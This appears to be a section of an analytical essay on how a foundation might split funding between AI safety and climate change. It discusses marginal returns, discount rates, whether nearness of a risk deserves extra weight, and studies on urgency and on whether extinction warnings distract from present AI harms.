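The comparison should be between what the next dollar would do in each field, though many people compare the size of the problems or what each field has achieved. In the baseline, climate has seven times the weight, but the first dollar does more good in AI. Past averages can also mislead. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* describes how the fund estimated the value of giving to an animal welfare charity. Its researchers could find only estimates of average past results. They combined two of these, and cut the one based on the charity's own figures for 2015 to 2024 by 70% to approximate the value of new donations. They called the 70% a rough guess, but it was probably a better guess than making no cut.

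Another error is to count the chance of human survival twice. The 0.69 factor for climate benefits already includes the possibility that AI kills everyone, so multiplying by a separate 92% chance of survival would wrongly lower it to 0.63. To avoid this, Rethink Priorities asks users to leave extinction out when they estimate how AI will change a fund's effectiveness, because the model accounts for extinction separately.

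Using the wrong time spans can also distort the comparison. Over the periods that matter for each risk, climate philanthropy is about 18 times as large as AI safety spending. Comparing 25 years of climate giving with one year of AI giving would give a ratio of nearly 190 and make AI look ten times as neglected as it is. Probabilities need the same care, because Christiano's "coin flip" covers three years, the superforecasters' 0.38% runs to 2100, and the AI researchers' median of 5% has no date.

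### When to calculate again

A foundation can work out in advance which input values would change its split, and it should recalculate when an input gets close to one of them. In the baseline, if another donor promised an extra $571 million for AI safety, the foundation should move its entire $1 billion to climate. Such news is likely. According to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder, so a change in its plans could change R for everyone. The arrival of donations from Anthropic's staff in 2027 would be another reason to recalculate.

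New forecasts of arrival dates matter less often than the attention they get suggests. A foundation that rebuilt its plans each time leading forecasters changed direction, as FutureSearch shows they did between 2025 and early 2026, would have wasted much of the effort. Under the existential outlook, no recent change in dates would have altered the split. A sceptic should pay closer attention to new estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because a rise from 0.38% to 0.83% is enough to reverse the decision.

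A binding international moratorium on superintelligence would call for a full recalculation, because it would delay the AI deadline, increase the total that others spend before then, and perhaps lower the risk itself. So would a new, well-checked estimate of climate damage, the discovery of an unusually cheap climate project, or evidence that a major AI safety method works or fails.

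## Test whether nearness deserves extra weight

Timing already affects the allocation through the discount rate, the money others have time to spend, and the chance that AI arrives before climate work pays off. Some people would also add an imminence weight for AI, simply because the danger is near. In the invented baseline, where the foundation splits its $1 billion evenly, multiplying AI's weight by only 1.4 would send the whole budget to AI.

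### The case for an imminence weight

If transformative AI arrives within five years, only people already working on its risks, or who could start very soon, can help make it safe. People born in the 2030s can help with the climate of 2090, and they will probably be richer and have better tools. It seems natural for people today to do the work nobody else can.

A near danger is easier to understand than a distant one, as Ord's idea of nearsightedness implies. A catastrophe that comes first can also make work on later ones pointless.

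### Where the calculation already counts these reasons

These are all good reasons to care about dates, but each depends on something that only tends to accompany nearness. Parfit made the same point about discounting in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. In one of his examples, radiation that escapes in 400 years is expected to kill fewer people than radiation that escapes next year, because someone will probably have invented a remedy by then. That makes the later deaths less likely, but no less important if they happen. Parfit wanted people to judge each reason separately, and the calculation so far accounts for each one separately.

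| Reason to favour a near risk | Where the calculation counts it |
|---|---|
| Fewer people can help in time | R, which is what others will spend before the deadline |
| People understand the risk better | Tractability, and the choice between acting now and waiting |
| The catastrophe could make later work pointless | The chance that AI arrives before climate work pays off |
| The harm comes sooner | The discount rate |
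| More of the victims are alive today | The choice of whose losses to count |

If an early deadline halves R for AI, the first dollar spent on AI is worth twice as much as before. If the foundation also doubled AI's weight because nobody else has time to help, it would count the same fact twice and value that dollar at four times as much as before.

Nearer risks also aren't always easier to predict. Scientists can predict the temperature in 2060, for a given path of emissions, with more confidence than anyone can predict what AI will do in 2030. A funder who can't see a distant risk clearly can still prepare for it by building general-purpose resources, such as money and political influence. Ord pointed out in his essay for the Global Priorities Project that poor foresight matters less for these resources because people can decide later how to use them.

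### Two risks alike except in date

A fair test of nearness changes only the date of the harm. Suppose one disaster has a 1% chance of killing a million people in 2036, and another has a 1% chance of killing a million people in 2086. Other people spend the same amount on each, a dollar reduces each probability equally, and the work on both has to happen this year. Eliminating either risk would save 10,000 lives on average. A funder who still favors preventing the earlier disaster has a pure time preference.

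Extinction is slightly different, because an earlier extinction also eliminates the years in between. Suppose humanity faces a 10% chance of extinction in 2035 and another 10% chance in 2085. Its chance of surviving both is 81%, and removing either risk raises that to 90%. The early catastrophe would make work on the later risk useless, but the later catastrophe would also limit the benefit of work on the early risk to the 50 years in between.

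Removing the earlier risk has the extra benefit of giving people a further 10% chance of living through the fifty years between the two risks, which is worth five years on average. If humanity could last another 10,000 years after 2085, removing the earlier risk is worth 905 years on average and removing the later one is worth 900. If only the first fifty years after 2085 count, the figures are 9.5 and 4.5. The earlier risk therefore deserves more effort, especially from someone who gives little weight to the far future. But the extra value comes from the fifty years between the risks, which an estimate of the size of the loss should already include.

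### A near risk that nothing can change

Suppose a company will release a dangerous AI system in three months, and the only known remedy takes six months to build. A grant to build the remedy would achieve nothing. Multiplying its value by an extra weight for nearness would still give zero, but a funder who treats nearness as a reason to act might approve the grant before asking whether it could help.

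The value of work rises as the deadline approaches, but only until there is too little time to finish, so a weight that always rises with nearness must be wrong. Suppose an AI project needs two years. On the spending assumed earlier, R is $20 billion if the deadline is nine years away and $8 billion if it is three, so a dollar spent on the project is worth 2.5 times as much with the nearer deadline. If the deadline is one year away, the dollar is worth nothing because the project can't be finished in time.

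Other work may still help after prevention is impossible. For example, a government could warn hospitals and disconnect vulnerable computer systems before the release. Those measures have their own deadlines, so a funder should judge them separately.

### A distant harm with a close deadline

If emissions in the next few decades push an ice sheet past its point of no return, the worst flooding may come after 2200, long after the last chance to prevent it. The argument that only people alive now can meet the deadline also applies to this harm, but an imminence weight based on the date of the harm would give the ice sheet low priority.

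A close deadline mainly affects what a funder should do first. Suppose a foundation has $100 million now and will receive another $100 million in 2031. One project would prevent a disaster in 2036 and can start as late as 2032. Another would help to save the ice sheet but has to start by 2028. Each costs $100 million. The foundation can pay for both if it starts with the ice-sheet project, but if it starts with the nearer disaster, it won't have money for the ice sheet until 2031, three years too late.

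Computer scientists use a similar rule, called "earliest deadline first", to decide which task a processor should run next. But the rule doesn't help a foundation that has only $100 million in total and has to give up one of the projects. The foundation should keep the project that does more good, even if that project has the later deadline.

### Changing only the AI deadline

The $1 billion example shows what happens if the AI deadline moves closer while everything about climate stays the same. In the baseline, other people spend $1 billion on AI and $10 billion on climate, and AI has one eighth of the total weight.

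Suppose the nearer deadline halves what others will spend on AI, to $500 million. Total spending on both risks, including the foundation's money, is then $11.5 billion. AI should receive one eighth of that, or $1.44 billion. Others provide $500 million of that, so the foundation gives about $940 million, or 94% of its budget.

A nearer deadline could also make the work less valuable, because researchers would have less time to turn results into working safeguards. If AI's weight falls from 1 to 0.5, AI should receive 0.5/7.5 of the $11.5 billion, or about $770 million. The foundation's contribution therefore falls to $270 million, or 27% of its budget.

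| Effect of the nearer deadline | Others' AI spending | AI's weight | AI's share of the foundation's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | $1 billion | 1 | 50% |
| Others spend half as much | $0.5 billion | 1 | 94% |
| Others spend half as much, and the work loses a third of its value | $0.5 billion | 0.67 | 50% |
| Others spend half as much, and the work loses half of its value | $0.5 billion | 0.5 | 27% |
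| Others spend the same, but the work loses half of its value | $1 billion | 0.5 | 0% |

Nearness can therefore raise or lower AI's priority. If it halves what others spend, AI's priority falls only if the work also loses more than a third of its value. If people would also be less prepared for early AI, the chance of catastrophe might double, which would offset halving the work's value and bring AI's share back to 94%. And if present work is 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, as Cotton-Barratt's colleagues guessed, AI should get the whole budget.

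Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a similar comparison between AI that can fully automate AI research by 2027, by 2035 or by 2045. The research organisation agrees that an early date leaves the risk more neglected and makes a takeover more likely. But a later date gives people more time to recruit researchers, raise money and learn what to do. The community working on these problems has grown by about 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would make it two to six times as large.

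Forethought also estimates that if people avoid an AI takeover, the future will be 30–50% more valuable if full automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. The main reason is that a very early transition makes it more likely that a few people will seize control. In the example, this would reduce AI's weight to between 0.67 and 0.77 and its share of the budget to between 50% and 64%. That would cancel most or all of the increase that came from others having less time to spend. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and its estimates are judgements.

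An early date may also affect researchers and donors differently. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on the earliest dates. Donors may do more good by preparing for dates closer to ten years away, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027.

### Rescue and identifiable victims

All of these calculations assume that the aim is to do as much good as possible, but many people also believe in duties that do not fit that aim. For example, most people think others should try to save a miner trapped underground, even if spending the same money on better safety equipment would prevent more deaths. Ethicists call this the rule of rescue. The duty feels stronger when the victim is an identifiable person than when the victim is a statistic.

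The rule of rescue is a poor argument for favouring AI safety over climate work. A research grant that slightly lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe is more like safety equipment than a rescue, because nobody can identify the people it saves. The identifiable people in immediate danger are those in floods, famines and wars, so someone who follows the rule should probably give to disaster relief before AI research or emissions cuts.

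An AI catastrophe might kill everyone, so a supporter could reply that we already know who the victims would be. That gives no special reason to work on AI, because the same people also face other dangers, including pandemics and nuclear war.

### Whether nearness strengthens a duty

Lloyd (2021) gives the most direct defence of giving nearness extra weight, in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*. He asks readers to imagine a woman trapped in a bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 in seventy years. She can stop only one of them. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should save the 5,000.

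Lloyd argues that nearness in time strengthens the duty to save people. He compares it to the special duties that many philosophers think we have to family, friends and fellow citizens. His claim is about what people ought to do, so he can accept that a death in seventy years is as bad as a death today. He also rejects the usual explanation for favoring people nearer in time, which is that we fail to imagine the future vividly. That may explain why someone neglects their own old age, but strangers in one town are no easier to picture than similar strangers in another.

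Lloyd supports this with a 2003 survey by the psychologist Shane Frederick, but its results were mixed. When Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324. In another question, 54% preferred saving 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years. Yet 64% said that a death from pollution next year and one 100 years from now were equally bad, and 80% preferred saving 100 lives in each of three generations to saving 300 in the present one. Frederick warned that asking people to compare lives now with lives later may lead them to think that later lives should count for less. Some respondents may also have doubted that the later programme would work.

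Taken at face value, the answer of 324 implies a discount rate of 1.2% a year. At that rate, a harm in year 10 has 1.8 times the weight of the same harm in year 60. Preferring the smaller town in the bunker example requires a rate of only 0.26% a year, at which the earlier harm has 1.14 times the weight of the later one.

A board that accepts Lloyd's argument should include it only in the discount rate. The sceptical outlook, for example, uses Nordhaus's market rate, which already includes 1% a year for pure time preference. That outlook gives AI about $10 million of the $1 billion. Multiplying AI's weight by a further 1.8 would raise this to about $700 million, mostly by counting the same preference twice.

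### Duties to people now alive

Arrow raised a related argument that appeals to family ties: earlier generations are more closely related to us than later ones. Mogensen's *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?* reports that Stern considered this the only ethical argument for pure time preference with "some traction".

Parfit accepted that people may give priority to their children, but doubted that this justifies a discount rate. A person might care more about their children than their grandchildren, but it is hard to see why the fifteenth generation should matter more than the sixteenth. Any discount for family distance should therefore level off. Lloyd likewise thinks that under any plausible discount, the weight given to people in the far future can never shrink towards zero.

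Parfit also argued that special ties don't excuse inflicting serious harm. If a government expected fallout from a nuclear test to kill several people, it could not justify moving the test to the Indian Ocean on the grounds that the victims would be foreigners. Emissions from people alive today will likewise harm people in 2200, so a country deciding how much to emit has less right to favour its own generation than a donor choosing whom to help.

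For funders who count only people already alive, the number of victims depends on when a disaster happens. If a third of today's people are still alive in 2086, a disaster that killed everyone that year should get a third of the weight of the same disaster next year. These funders don't need to give nearness any extra weight, because the number of victims already reflects the date.

Counting only people alive today does not always favour caution about AI, either. These people will die of old age or disease if nothing changes, so Bostrom compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery. He warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full judgement would have to include other factors, such as the risk to humanity's future.

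### Climate change as the nearer risk

Hinton thought AI might be more urgent than climate change partly because the danger was close. Climate advocates can use the same argument, since climate change is already killing people through heat and floods. Extra weight for nearness could therefore favour climate change if the nearer risk is the one already doing harm, or AI, on Ord's dates, if it is the one whose worst expected losses come sooner.

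Critics of AI safety make a similar argument about AI's own harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Someone who puts extinction from AI ahead of climate change because it is nearer would have to explain why today's biased or fraudulent uses of AI should not come first. The obvious answer, that extinction would be far worse, relies on the size of the loss rather than its nearness.

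The present harm from climate change is also a poor guide to which climate projects to fund. Cutting emissions this year can do almost nothing for people who face a heatwave next summer, while cooling centres and better warnings could save many of them. The strongest reasons to cut emissions concern later damage.

Campaigners have a practical reason to emphasise present harm, whatever its moral importance. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action on AI, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. This is useful evidence about persuasion, but it does not show which harms deserve more money.

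### Whether urgency misleads people

Psychologists have tested whether a deadline can draw people to a less rewarding task. Zhu and two colleagues describe five experiments in *The Mere Urgency Effect* (2018). According to the Press Herald newspaper, the first involved 124 people who chose between two similar writing tasks, one with a reward of three chocolates and the other with a reward of five. Nearly everyone chose five when the tasks had no deadlines. The researchers told another group that the three-chocolate task would expire in 10 minutes and the other in 24 hours, and 31% of that group chose the smaller reward.

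Later experiments used money and produced similar results. In one, people chose between a task paying 12 cents and one paying 16 cents, and could easily have met either deadline. Those who felt busy were more likely to choose the urgent task. Zhu and her colleagues concluded that urgency has an appeal separate from the payoff.

If this effect is real, a funder should be suspicious of a strong feeling that the nearest risk must come first. But most people in the chocolate experiment still chose the larger reward, and participants had little reason to think hard about a difference of two chocolates or four cents. The effect also can't show that concern about AI is a mistake, because the experiments used deadlines that didn't matter, while a real AI deadline would matter a great deal.

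Wu (2024), in *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, found almost the opposite in two experiments for a master's thesis. Participants played a game in which tasks had different deadlines and were worth about 50 to 450 points. They could not finish every task, and their points determined a bonus of up to $1. Most gave too much priority to valuable tasks and too little to deadlines, which lowered their scores. Those who planned the whole order in advance came close to the best possible score.

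The two sets of results may differ because Wu's rewards varied more, or because her participants had to manage a long list rather than make a single choice. Her instructions also told people to earn as many points as possible, which may have drawn their attention to the values. She notes that following deadlines was often close to the best strategy in her game, so it is hard to tell which method people used. She also excluded many more participants from one condition than from the other.

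It is unclear how reliable the mere urgency effect is. FORRT's *Journal of Consumer Research* lists 38 studies that other researchers have tried to replicate from the journal that published the effect, but the effect is not among them. Of the 38, 24 failed to replicate, although researchers may tend to repeat studies they already doubt. A broader project by Zwaan, Nosek, Errington and their colleagues gives a fairer base rate. They tried to replicate claims from 164 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018, and succeeded for about half of the papers.

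Wu's result about planning may be the more useful one for a foundation. A board could list its possible grants, with their values and deadlines, before reviewing any single application. That would protect the board from giving in to a false deadline or forgetting a real one.

### Whether warnings about AI distract from other harms

The best experimental evidence on whether talk of an AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific and balanced each sample by gender and political ideology.

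Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how serious they would be.

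The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

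In the second experiment, however, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after an adjustment for the large number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3. A drop as large as 0.42 therefore looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

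The experiments measured what people said in a survey after reading a few headlines. They did not follow people for months or measure where they gave money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results leave open whether governments and funders are distracted, since officials have limited time and a new policy agenda can push aside an older one. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants how important other societal issues were, which is closer to the choice between AI and climate, but the main text of their article does not report the answers.

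Evidence about institutions is harder to interpret because many things changed at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction created hype and investment that distracted from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased both investment in AI and worry about where AI might lead. It accepts that warnings could distract people if they were only about imaginary future systems and openly played down present harms.

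Climate spending so far shows no sign of a large diversion to AI. Public warnings that AI could cause human extinction became common in 2023, yet foundations gave 30% more to cutting emissions in 2024 than the year before. Climate giving might have grown even faster without the attention to AI, and the larger sums now going to AI safety came later.
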